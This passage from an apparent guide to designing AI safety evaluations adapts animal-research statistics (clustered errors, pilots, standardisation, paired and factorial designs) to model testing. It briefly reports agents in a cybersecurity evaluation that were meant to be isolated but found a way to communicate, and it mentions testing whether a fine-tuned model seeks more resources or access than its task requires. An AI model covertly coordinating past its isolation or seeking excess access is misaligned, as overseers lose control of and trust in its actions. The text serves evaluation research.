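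The simple design effect predicted a ratio of only 2.77. It assumes an unlimited number of templates, but the evaluation with 100 templates used a large share of those available, so its result depended less on which ones were drawn. Qiu's full formula accounts for this by multiplying the variance between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources drawn and T is the number that exist. That part of the variance is zero when an evaluation uses every source.

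For SWE-bench, Qiu used the public results of ten systems to predict the loss of precision for 119 others. With two or more repositories, the median prediction was within 3% of the median result, and using three systems worked nearly as well as using ten. Individual systems varied more, and with two repositories the middle half had ratios between 1.13 and 1.37. ρ therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and an evaluator should estimate it again when the new results arrive. Both benchmarks measure capability, so ρ could be quite different for harmful requests.

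### Clustered standard errors

Miller warned in 2024 against treating related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while one that allowed for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as large. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors, about 9, so the questions gave as precise an estimate as roughly 1,000 independent ones would.

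The larger figure is a clustered standard error. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up these deviations within each source, and squares each total:

> clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared totals) / n

Here n is the number of items. The result is close to the ordinary standard error if the scores within a passage are unrelated, because their deviations mostly cancel, but it grows if a model tends to get a whole passage right or wrong, because the deviations add up. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction was only 10%. Software can also account for correlation within sources by resampling whole sources, as Chandrahas does in *evalci*.

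Both methods need enough sources to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu found that intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench, intervals from resampling repositories contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no information about the others.

An evaluator with so few sources has to get ρ from other data and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With ρ from the pilots, this correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated evaluations. The correction did not work for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage there was 76% with ten templates. A test of whether a model can ever complete a dangerous task may well use a score like this.

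### Runs that influence one another

Runs can also become related during the test. Lazic and colleagues compare animals that affect one another to students who copy answers when the examiner leaves the room. The students' marks become more alike, so the spread looks too small, and only the average of the whole class is still usable. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate.

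A value of ρ estimated from isolated runs may not hold for runs that have had contact like this. The evaluator may have to count all the runs that shared a channel as one unit, as an animal researcher does with animals that share a cage. It is safer to give each run its own files, memory and network, and to check the logs for contact before calculating any standard error.

### Labelling units and running a pilot

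The following procedure adapts Qiu's recipe to safety evaluations:

1. Write down the claim and what it generalises to, such as new requests, newly trained models or new attackers. This determines the unit.
2. Label every item with its source, traced back as far as possible. GSM-Symbolic's easier and harder templates come from the same 100 questions, and Qiu's first attempt to separate pilot from test data by template left most of the pilot's questions in both.
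3. Fix the mix of subjects and difficulty before estimating ρ. Otherwise ρ will include differences that the evaluator could have removed by design. On MATH-500, a benchmark with no labelled sources, the formula appeared to detect related items, but the problem vanished once every sample had the same mix.
4. Look for item-by-item results from earlier models on the same evaluation. If there are none, run a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. In Qiu's tests, predictions from six sources could be wrong by 38%.
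5. Predict the standard error for each affordable combination of sources and items, and choose one that meets the target. Afterwards, report the number of sources beside the number of items.

A pilot for a safety evaluation also cannot provide an estimate of ρ if it produces no harmful behaviour, because every score is then the same.

Animal researchers run pilots partly for practical reasons. The Canadian Council on Animal Care (CCAC) suggests them for testing an experiment's logistics and finding out the likely response. A few runs can reveal a broken tool or an impossible task in an AI evaluation, and this check is nearly always worth doing. Estimating ρ takes many more runs. Qiu's pilot for GSM-Symbolic used 2,560 model calls, while the evaluation it was meant to plan needed only 1,600.

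A pilot of that size is worth running if a team will reuse the estimate, for instance when testing successive versions of a model during training. Each completed evaluation then serves as a pilot for the next, without extra runs. For a single evaluation with plenty of sources, the evaluator can skip the pilot and take one item per source, using as many sources as the budget allows.

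## Standardising test conditions without narrowing the claim

The calculations so far took the variance of the scores as given. Animal researchers also try to reduce it before the experiment begins, and an evaluator can do the same by standardising the harness, the judge and the model's settings. But the result then applies directly only to the conditions tested, and some kinds of standardisation do not reduce the variance.

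### Uniform animals in uniform housing

Breeders produce an inbred mouse strain by mating brothers with sisters, usually for at least 20 generations. The resulting mice are almost identical genetically, and each carries two matching copies of nearly every gene. Crossing two inbred strains produces F1 (first filial generation) hybrids. These are also nearly identical to one another, but they carry two different copies of every gene that differs between the parent strains.

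Laboratories also buy disease-free stock, because an infection makes some animals sicker than others, which adds variation unrelated to the experiment. Housing has become more uniform too. *IntelliCage*, a review of an automated system for testing mice, describes strict control of light, temperature and humidity, with minimal contact with people and germs.

The savings can be even larger than in the anaemia example. Jay (1955), in *Variation in Response of Various Mouse Strains to Hexobarbital (Evipal)*, injected mice with a barbiturate and timed how long they slept. The standard deviation was between 2 and 6 minutes in ten inbred strains and 14.5 minutes in non-inbred Swiss mice. One Swiss mouse did not react to the drug, and two slept for 97 minutes.

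Comparing two groups with 80% power requires roughly 15.7 × variance / difference² animals per group. To detect a 5-minute change in sleeping time, an experimenter would need about 132 Swiss mice per group, but only about a dozen from the inbred A/L strain, whose sleeping times had a standard deviation of 4.2 minutes.

### Uniform genes and varied responses

Other researchers got the opposite result. Biggers (2001), in *Research in the Canine Block*, recalls measuring responses to oestrogen in Sydney in the early 1950s. His outbred mice varied so much that he and Peter Claringbold spent months breeding inbred ones, but these varied even more. F1 hybrids between the two inbred strains were more uniform than either parent strain. In London, Anne McLaren and Donald Michie had independently found the same pattern in how long mice slept after a different barbiturate. Jay described McLaren and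 Michie's inbred mice as no more uniform than the others, rather than less uniform, but in both accounts inbreeding did not reduce variation.

Michie suggested in 1955 that unfamiliar conditions make animals more variable even when the conditions are the same for every animal. He tested this with McLaren and Biggers by moving pregnant mice into rooms at a constant 5, 21 or 28°C. Body weight varied more within litters in the cold and hot rooms than in the temperate one, but the difference faded as the young grew. Inbreeding may act as a similar stress, which F1 hybrids withstand better because their gene copies differ.

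Three researchers concluded in 1958 that holding a condition constant is useless if the chosen level itself increases variation. The best conditions seemed to be those that "promote the general vigor of the colony". Chance (1957), in *The contribution of environment to uniformity*, likewise found that animals were most uniform in the environment that was best for their well-being. Reynolds (2024), in *Study design*, similarly says that stress in barren standardised cages greatly increases uncontrolled variation.

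F1 hybrids are not always the better choice. C.K. Chai of the Jackson Laboratory, which breeds research mice, argued in 1960 that the precision of a drug test depends on the standard deviation divided by the slope of the response to dose. If hybrids vary 20% less but also respond 20% less to each increase in dose, the test is no more precise. Chai found no advantage for hybrids in several hormone tests, and Meier and Fuller, in *Responses to Drugs*, conclude that the only way to find out which animals suit a given test is to try them. In a comparison of inbred and outbred mice on 26 measures, described by the Jackson Laboratory, the inbred mice varied less on six, more on three, and about equally on 17.

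### What an evaluator can hold constant

Evaluators can hold the following conditions constant, mostly at little cost:

| Condition | How to hold it constant | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Use a dated version or a stored copy of the weights | The company updates the model partway through |
| Harness | Save the system prompt and the control-loop code | A small edit changes how the model works |
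| Tools | Record their versions and use stored web pages | The same search returns different pages on different days |
| Environment | Start every run from the same saved state | Files from one run help or hinder the next |
| Judge | Keep the same judge, version and marking guide | Scoring becomes stricter or more lenient |
| Limits on time and text | Give every run the same allowance and log those that reach it | A slow server cuts some attempts short |

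A constant condition can still be a bad one, as the cold room was. If many runs need about 30 minutes, a time limit of exactly 30 minutes makes their success or failure depend on small differences in server speed. A longer limit is just as uniform and adds less variation.

Some variation in test conditions is a fault in the test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing gave models MMLU's multiple-choice questions in five wordings. He excluded one because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Across the other four, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept the faulty wording and marked the cut-off answers wrong, wording would have accounted for 70%.

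### Lowering the temperature

Standardising the temperature at zero would, in principle, eliminate run variance. At temperature 1, the software draws each piece of text according to the model's probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the likelier pieces. At zero, it always takes the likeliest piece, so every repeat should be identical.

Miller shows why this need not make a score more precise. Take his earlier example, in which the chance of success varies evenly across items from 0 to 1, and suppose each item is a true-or-false question that the model answers in one word. If those are the chances at temperature 1, then at temperature zero the model is always right on items where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the rest. Half the items now have an average score of 1 and half have 0, which triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4:

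| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Run variance | 1/6 | 0 |
| Standard error, 100 items run once | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error, 100 items run ten times | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |

With one run per item, the change makes no difference. With ten, it is harmful, because repeats average out only run variance.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. In Miller's other example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across items, so its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero. The variance of a single run falls by about 16%, but the estimate is 8 points too high for anyone who uses the model at temperature 1. Similarly, a model that gives a harmful one-word answer in one run out of ten at temperature 1 would appear never to do so at temperature zero.

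For one-word answers given without prior reasoning, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. This removes the variance between runs, as unlimited repeats would, without changing the temperature. The method does not work for models that reason at length or use tools.

In practice, temperature zero does not even make such runs repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two harnesses, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They made ten full passes with each combination at the developer's suggested temperature and ten more at zero, 60,000 runs in all. Within each set of ten passes, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between passes was not lower at temperature zero for any of the six combinations, and it was higher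 for four. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected fall.

The remaining randomness comes from rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. A tiny difference can change which token (piece of text) is most likely. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and ended with a broken repair. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

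Temperature zero did change some scores. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Devstral-2's score hardly changed in the first harness (63.5% and 63.8%). Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature people will use, and repeat runs where the variance between them is large enough to matter.

For DeepSWE-preview at its suggested temperature, variance between runs was about a quarter of the total variance. A score of 31.4% on 500 independent tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the standard deviation between runs on the same tasks was 1.0 point (1.0²/2.1² ≈ 0.23). In the other harness, run variance was about half of the total.

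### Precise results from a single laboratory

Holding test conditions constant limits what a result can show, even when the conditions are well chosen. In 1999, John Crabbe and colleagues compared the behaviour of several mouse strains in three laboratories, with housing and procedures as similar as they could make them. The laboratories still got different results, and the differences between strains depended on the laboratory.

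Hanno Würbel, a specialist in animal welfare, argued in 2000 that stricter standardisation could make such disagreements worse. He used the term "standardisation fallacy" for the belief that standardisation makes results reproducible. Genes and surroundings interact, so a laboratory that keeps both constant learns a drug's effect for only one combination. Richter and colleagues supported the argument in 2009 with data on mouse behaviour.

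Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated the size of the problem from 50 published studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. Together, the studies indicated that cooling reduces the damaged area of the brain by 48%, which the researchers took as the true effect. They then simulated new experiments with 24 animals, drawing the results from one of the original studies or from several:

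| Laboratories | Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect | Share of experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Adding more animals in one laboratory made the intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around that laboratory's own effect. But with only 12 animals in total, experiments spread over three laboratories missed the effect more often (36% of the time) than experiments in one laboratory (30%). Simulations of 12 other treatments showed the same gain in reliability from using several laboratories.

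These simulations show that one laboratory's results are a poor guide to those of others, but they do not show that standardisation is the reason. According to *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary published with the study, the original experiments also differed in the animals' strains and ages. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that some of the published results may also be biased.

*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* gives the usual argument for uniform animals, which is that they make a test more sensitive, so it needs fewer animals. In toxicity testing, some researchers preferred varied mice because one of them might reveal a rare, dangerous reaction. Meier and Fuller doubted this reasoning, since a rare reaction in mice, or its absence, proves little about rare reactions in people. They valued the more reliable measurements that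 uniform mice provide.

Deliberately adding variation to make results more replicable has proved difficult. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment repeated in six laboratories. Each laboratory tested one group of mice from a single breeder's site and another group from five sites. The mixed groups did not vary more internally than the uniform groups, and their results did not agree better between laboratories. About 76% of the mixed groups' results fell within the interval for the combined estimate, compared with 74% for the uniform groups. Breeding site accounted for only 4% of the variation and the laboratory for 11%, so mixing the sites could have little effect. The researchers add that earlier attempts to introduce variation, such as varying the cage size or using several experimenters,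 were also too weak.

Making laboratories more alike has had mixed results too. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a mouse study in which a shared protocol greatly reduced the differences between laboratories, and an analysis of ecological experiments in which similar methods brought no consistent improvement. In trials meant to confirm a treatment, laboratories now often follow one protocol and use the remaining differences between them to test how widely the result holds, as *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials* describes. Researchers can also use more than one strain while keeping each group uniform, as Festing did with four.

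### Variance from judges, wordings and harnesses

An evaluation with one harness, one judge and one set of instructions resembles an experiment in a single laboratory. Messing's method measures how much each of these choices matters. The evaluator tries several options for each in combination, estimates the variance due to each, and predicts the precision of other designs. In simplified form, with n items, V wordings, J judges and K repeats of each combination,

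> variance of the average = item variance / n + wording variance / V + judge variance / J + interactions + repeat variance / (n × V × J × K)

The interactions cover cases such as two judges disagreeing about particular answers. Adding items does not reduce the wording or judge terms, so with one wording and one judge the variance can never fall below the sum of those two terms.

Messing's safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. He collected 141 answers from four models to 36 requests. Three judge models scored each answer as safe or unsafe, repeatedly and under five wordings of their instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. The judges' disagreements about particular answers added 17%, and their differing reactions to the wording added 12%. The answers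 themselves contributed 21%, and scoring the same answer again contributed less than 0.5%.

Three judges are too few to estimate the variation among judges precisely, although the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn. The models answered each request only once, so these figures do not measure how much a model's answers vary between runs.

In this example and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The corrected errors apply to a claim that should hold for other judges and wordings. They are too large for a claim about these three judges alone, and in Messing's simulations the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

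Adding items can make the usual intervals less reliable, as can adding animals in one laboratory. Messing showed this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

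For the safety example, Messing predicts that using three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error of a single-judge design at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and scoring everything eight times would reduce the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. With the same budget, using fewer items and more judges would lower the standard error by 9%, but would not correct errors that all the judges share.

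Harnesses can matter in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. These intervals account only for variation between repeats of the same tasks in one harness. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses and found that changing the harness shifted models' scores relative to one another, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. After he allowed for this and for the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

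### Deciding what to fix and what to vary

An evaluator should fix any condition that is the same wherever the claim applies, and any condition whose variation would be a fault, such as whether a tool works. The fixed level should match real use, even if another level would give less variance. If the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, the evaluator should instead choose the level that best brings out the model's abilities.

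If a condition affects the score and differs across the uses the claim covers, it is worth varying on purpose. Messing recommends a small pilot that tests combinations of the plausible options. Breeding site in the mouse study and wording on MMLU had little effect, so the evaluator can fix conditions like these and report that they were fixed.

Varying a condition need not take more runs, because the evaluator can divide the items among its levels. Suppose a model scores 50% on 300 items, so that its standard error from items and runs is 2.9 points, and that scores differ between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For a claim about harnesses in general,

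> one harness: √(2.9² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.5 points
>
> three harnesses, 100 random items in each: √(2.9² + 3.5²/3) ≈ 3.5 points

A one-harness design would need about 15,000 items to match the three-harness design. The saving in items has to outweigh the work of building two more harnesses. Three harnesses are also too few to estimate the variation between them well, so the evaluator needs an estimate from earlier data or has to limit the claim to the three tested.

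The evaluator should also report the results for each condition separately, because an average can hide the condition that matters most. If a model helps with 2% of harmful requests in each of two harnesses and 20% in a third, the average is 8%, but an attacker can choose the third.

An evaluator should state which conditions stayed fixed and the range of those that varied. After testing one harness, the evaluator could write, "In this harness, at temperature 1 and according to this judge, the model helped with 8% of requests of this kind." After testing three, the evaluator could replace "in this harness" with "on average across these three harnesses". To claim that "the model helps with 8% of harmful requests", the evaluator would need to sample from all the harnesses, settings and judges the claim covers.

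## Comparing models with paired, blocked and factorial designs

Many safety decisions depend on a comparison, such as whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. Comparing two models on the same items can take far fewer runs than measuring each model separately, because much of the variation between items affects both scores equally and drops out of the difference. Animal researchers get the same benefit from blocks and crossovers, and they use factorial designs to study several factors with the same animals.

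### Blocks and crossovers

A randomised block design splits an experiment into blocks, which Festing and Altman call "mini-experiments". The researcher groups animals that are similar or handled at the same time, then assigns treatments at random within each block.

Festing, in *The design and statistical analysis of experiments involving laboratory animals*, gives an example with dishes of rat thymus cells. The experiment tested whether two compounds, CGP and STAU, increase cell death. Each of three weeks was a block with one dish per treatment:

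| Week | Untreated | CGP | STAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 398 | 421 |
| 2 | 423 | 432 | 459 |
| 3 | 308 | 320 | 329 |

The treatments rank in the same order every week, even though the untreated dish in week 2 scored higher than the STAU dish in week 1. The unexplained standard deviation is 9.7 when the analysis compares dishes within weeks, but 61 when it ignores the weeks, and STAU's average effect of 38 can then no longer be distinguished from noise.

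In a crossover design, each animal receives several treatments in random order and serves as its own block. The experimental unit is one animal for one period, so three animals that each receive four treatments provide 12 units. But an animal in its fourth period is older, may still have traces of an earlier drug in its body, and may remember the test.

A language model restarted without memory has none of these problems. Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment, but a model can answer the same question any number of times independently. An evaluator can therefore test one model under two system prompts in any order, or at the same time, as long as the model version and starting files stay the same. Alternating the two conditions within each session also guards against changes in the server or the judge, as the weekly blocks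 did for the cells.

### Running both models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, each item is a block and each model is a treatment. Festing and Altman note that with only two treatments, the standard analysis of a block design is equivalent to a paired t-test, which analyzes the differences within pairs.

For n items, let A and B be the two models' scores on an item. The variance of the average difference is

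> [variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B] / n

The covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together across items. It is usually positive when both models attempt the same items, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. It would be zero if the models attempted different random items.

Suppose two models each receive the same 400 harmful requests once. Model A helps with 48 of them (12%) and model B with 32 (8%). Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of 4.1, so the evaluator could not say which model is safer. But suppose both models helped with 24 of the same requests, so that only A helped with another 24 and only B with another 8. For yes-or-no scores, the variance of the difference depends only on these disagreements:

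> 0.06 + 0.02 − (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0784

Pairing reduces the margin of error to 2.7 points, which is small enough to show that B helped less often. An unpaired comparison would need about 914 requests per model for the same precision. The evaluator can pair the results after the runs are finished if the results for each item are still available. If several requests share a source, the evaluator should calculate clustered standard errors from the paired differences.

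### The number of items a comparison needs

Pairing removes shared item difficulty but not run variance, because chance in one model's run has no connection with chance in the other's. Miller therefore separates the two in the sample-size formula:

> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and D is the variance, across items, of the true difference between the models. R_A and R_B are the models' run variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per item. z₁ and z₂ correspond to the significance level and the power. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

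Miller again gives each model an item variance of 1/12. If the correlation between the two models' average scores on each item is one third, the covariance is 1/36 and

> D = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/36 = 1/9

compared with 1/6 for unrelated items. Miller states the correlation as 0.5, but his value of 1/9 for D requires one third. If there is no run variance, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items. A correlation of 0.5 would make D 1/12 and lower this to about 727. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

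That is optimistic for models that reason at length or use tools, because the evaluator cannot read the probability of a correct answer directly. If each model has a run variance of 1/6 and attempts each item once, the bracketed term in the formula grows from 1/9 to 4/9, and the comparison needs nearly 3,900 items.

Repeated runs can make up for some of this when items are scarce. With 198 items and those variances, Miller finds that running each item ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Running 1,980 different items once each would take the same number of runs and lower it to about 4.2 points, so new items are better if the evaluator can get them.

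### How much pairing and repeats save in practice

Wang measured both kinds of variance across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For two models of similar ability that each attempt every item once, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. The unpaired variance is about twice that, so pairing alone typically halves the number of items needed.

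In most of these comparisons, run variance was larger than the item variance left after pairing. This is compatible with the earlier findings that items account for most of the variance in a single model's score, because pairing removes much of the item variance but none of the run variance. Repeats therefore help more when making paired comparisons than when measuring one model.

Wang illustrates the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

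| Analysis | Observed difference needed for significance at 5% (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 |

These are the differences an evaluator must observe to reach significance, not minimum detectable effects. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row.

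The gain can be larger for closely related models. Wang compared two versions trained from the same starting point on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In a paired analysis with one run per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the relative sizes of run variance and item variance could be different for harmful requests. They also depend on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, run variance was larger than item variance at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

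The average score can also be the wrong measure. In one of Wang's examples, model A solves each problem in 10% of runs, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But someone who can check the answers and keep trying will eventually solve every problem with A and only half with B. If the problems were steps in an attack, A could be more dangerous. With enough repeats, even a one-point difference becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

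### Giving both models the same random numbers

Evaluators can reduce the remaining run variance by using the same random numbers to sample from both models. A common way to choose the next token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random numbers for two models, so a token that gets a large one has the same advantage in both. In practice, evaluators do this by running both models with the same random seed.

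Suppose model A answers "yes" to a harmful question in 30% of runs and model B in 20%. If the models use separate random numbers, the variance of the difference for one pair of runs is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37. If they share random numbers and there are only two possible answers, A says "yes" whenever B does, and A alone says "yes" in 10% of runs. The variance is then 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, about a quarter as large. Each model still says "yes" as often as before, so the average difference does not change.

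Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For two Llama models of about one billion and three billion parameters, shared numbers made the comparison equally accurate with 40% fewer samples on computer science questions. The reduction was as high as 75% for very similar models, but essentially zero for very different ones.

Sharing random numbers would be most useful for longer answers, where an evaluator cannot read the probabilities directly, but one different token can make the two texts diverge. Sharing them lowered the standard error by 13 to 17% in the next paper's comparisons between a small model and later stages of its training, which used answers of up to 768 tokens. The same precision would therefore need roughly a quarter to a third fewer runs.

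The method also requires that the models share a token vocabulary and that the evaluator can control how each token is drawn. A company can use it to compare versions of its own model, but an outside evaluator would usually need the company's help.

Sharing random numbers between models is not suitable for every kind of score. When a judge picks the better of two answers, it can change how often each model wins, and even the ranking of three or more models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that an original Llama model and a compressed copy tied for first place with separate numbers, while the original won with shared ones. Even unlimited runs would not remove this difference, because the two procedures measure different things.

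### Scoring only the answers that affect the difference

Similar models often give identical answers, particularly when they share the same randomness. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose a model and three updated versions all give the same answer. Scoring every occurrence takes four judgements, while scoring the answer once and reusing the score takes one. If the evaluator wants only the differences between the updates and the original, no judgement is needed because the answer's score cancels out.

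For small updates to two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the judgements that remained after reusing stored scores. The result was exactly the same as if the judge had scored everything. To get so many matching answers, Zhang and colleagues first drew an answer from the original model. For each update, they then kept this answer with a probability that depended on how likely the update was to give it, and otherwise drew a different one. This preserves each model's distribution of answers. When they drew the answers independently, they could skip almost no judgements.

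In a larger test with three training runs, the complete procedure reached the same precision for 46 to 51% less money, including the cost of generating the answers. Most of the saving came from matched sampling, which needed eight draws per prompt instead of sixteen. Skipping judgements saved only about 2% when the evaluator wanted all three differences, because later versions gave fewer identical answers. The researchers chose the target precision after the runs were complete, so the savings may not hold in other experiments.

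Skipping the judgement when both versions give the same answer is risky in a safety evaluation, because the judge never sees a dangerous answer that they share. The evaluator learns that the update is no worse than the original, but not whether either version is safe. Reporting the original model's own score as well requires all the judgements again, so none can be skipped.

### Several strains in one experiment

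A factorial design tests combinations of two or more factors in one experiment. For example, an experiment with treated and untreated animals of both sexes has four groups. The researcher estimates the effect of the treatment by comparing all the treated animals with all the untreated ones, and the effect of sex by comparing all the males with all the females, so every animal contributes to both estimates. If the treatment works differently in males and females, the two factors interact.

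Strain is a factor that can determine whether an experiment detects an effect. Festing, Diamanti and Turton (2001) gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol succinate to four inbred strains of mice and to outbred CD-1 mice. Shaw, Festing and colleagues report in *Use of Factorial Designs to Optimize Animal Experiments and Reduce Animal Use* that, at the highest dose, white blood cell counts fell by 2.52 standard deviations in the inbred CBA strain but only 0.44 in the CD-1 mice, too little to be statistically significant. Detecting falls of these sizes with 90% power would take four mice per group with the CBA strain and 90 per group with CD-1 mice.

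A researcher may not know in advance which strain is sensitive. Festing (2015) notes that some strains are totally resistant to doses that cause cancer in others, so a test on one strain can miss a carcinogen. He proposes dividing the same number of animals among two or more strains.

An experiment in Festing's slides shows how well this can work with only 16 mice. It tested whether diallyl sulphide, a compound in garlic, raises the activity of a liver enzyme. Each of two blocks, run months apart, contained one treated and one untreated mouse from each of four inbred strains. Average activity rose by 239 units, with a standard error of 27, so the overall effect was clear. The rise was about 420 units in the A/J strain but only about 120 in the NIH strain. The standard error for a single strain was 54, so the NIH result on its own did not establish a response, and a test on NIH mice alone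 could have missed the effect.

### A factorial test of model, prompt and harness

An evaluator can use prompts and harnesses as an animal researcher uses strains. Suppose a company wants to compare an old model with a new one, under a standard or a role-play system prompt, in a harness with or without tools. These three factors have eight combinations. Running the same 100 harmful requests once in each takes 800 runs and might give these harm rates:

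| Model | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Standard | 2% | 2% |
| Old | Role-play | 2% | 2% |
| New | Standard | 2% | 2% |
| New | Role-play | 2% | 18% |

Each factor's average effect comes from comparing 400 runs with another 400. The more traditional approach, changing one factor at a time from a starting combination, takes four conditions. Making the same comparison for each factor would take 400 runs per condition, or 1,600 in total, twice as many as the factorial design.

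Changing one factor at a time would also miss the danger. If the evaluator starts with the old model, the standard prompt and no tools, changing any one factor leaves the harm rate at 2%. The rate rises only when the new model, the role-play prompt and the tools are combined. A factorial design includes this combination, but the new model's overall harm rate is 6%, an average that hides much of the increase. The evaluator therefore has to examine the individual combinations and test for interactions. According to Festing's slides, only about half of 153 neuroscience papers with factorial designs analysed them correctly.

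Interactions also take more runs to measure. To find out whether tools increase harm more in the new model than in the old one, the evaluator subtracts the effect of tools in the old model from their effect in the new one. Each of these effects is estimated from half of the runs, which doubles the variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. The 16-point jump in the table is large enough to detect with 100 runs per combination, but a 3-point one would not be.

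### What a fractional factorial saves

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations. Shaw and colleagues describe an experiment with eight factors, where testing every combination would have required 256 groups. They chose a balanced set of 16, a fractional factorial design, assuming that interactions among many factors were negligible.

That assumption can be dangerous in a safety test. A half fraction of the example above would contain four of the eight combinations. There are two balanced ways to choose them:

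- One half leaves out the new model with role-play and tools. Every harm rate is 2%, and the evaluator sees no problem.
- The other half includes it, along with the three combinations that differ from the starting point by a single change. Each factor now appears to raise the harm rate by 8 points on its own, although none of them does.

In the second half, each factor's own effect is mixed up with the interaction of the other two. The evaluator would at least know that something was wrong and could run the remaining combinations.

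Fractional designs may also save less in model evaluations than in animal experiments. Shaw and colleagues note that the precision of the average effects depends on the total number of animals, not on the number in each group. Extra groups are a burden in an animal house, whereas changing a system prompt takes almost no work. An evaluator with 800 runs could spread them over all 256 combinations of eight factors, about three runs in each, and still compare 400 runs with 400 for every factor. A fraction is more useful when each combination needs a new harness or an expensive environment. Neither a full nor a fractional design gives much protection against a harm that occurs in only one of the 256 combinations. An evaluator who already suspects a particular combination would do better to test it directly with more runs.

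### An interaction that hid a harmful change

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found an interaction of this kind between a model's training and its reasoning setting. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He then asked questions to test, among other things, whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required.

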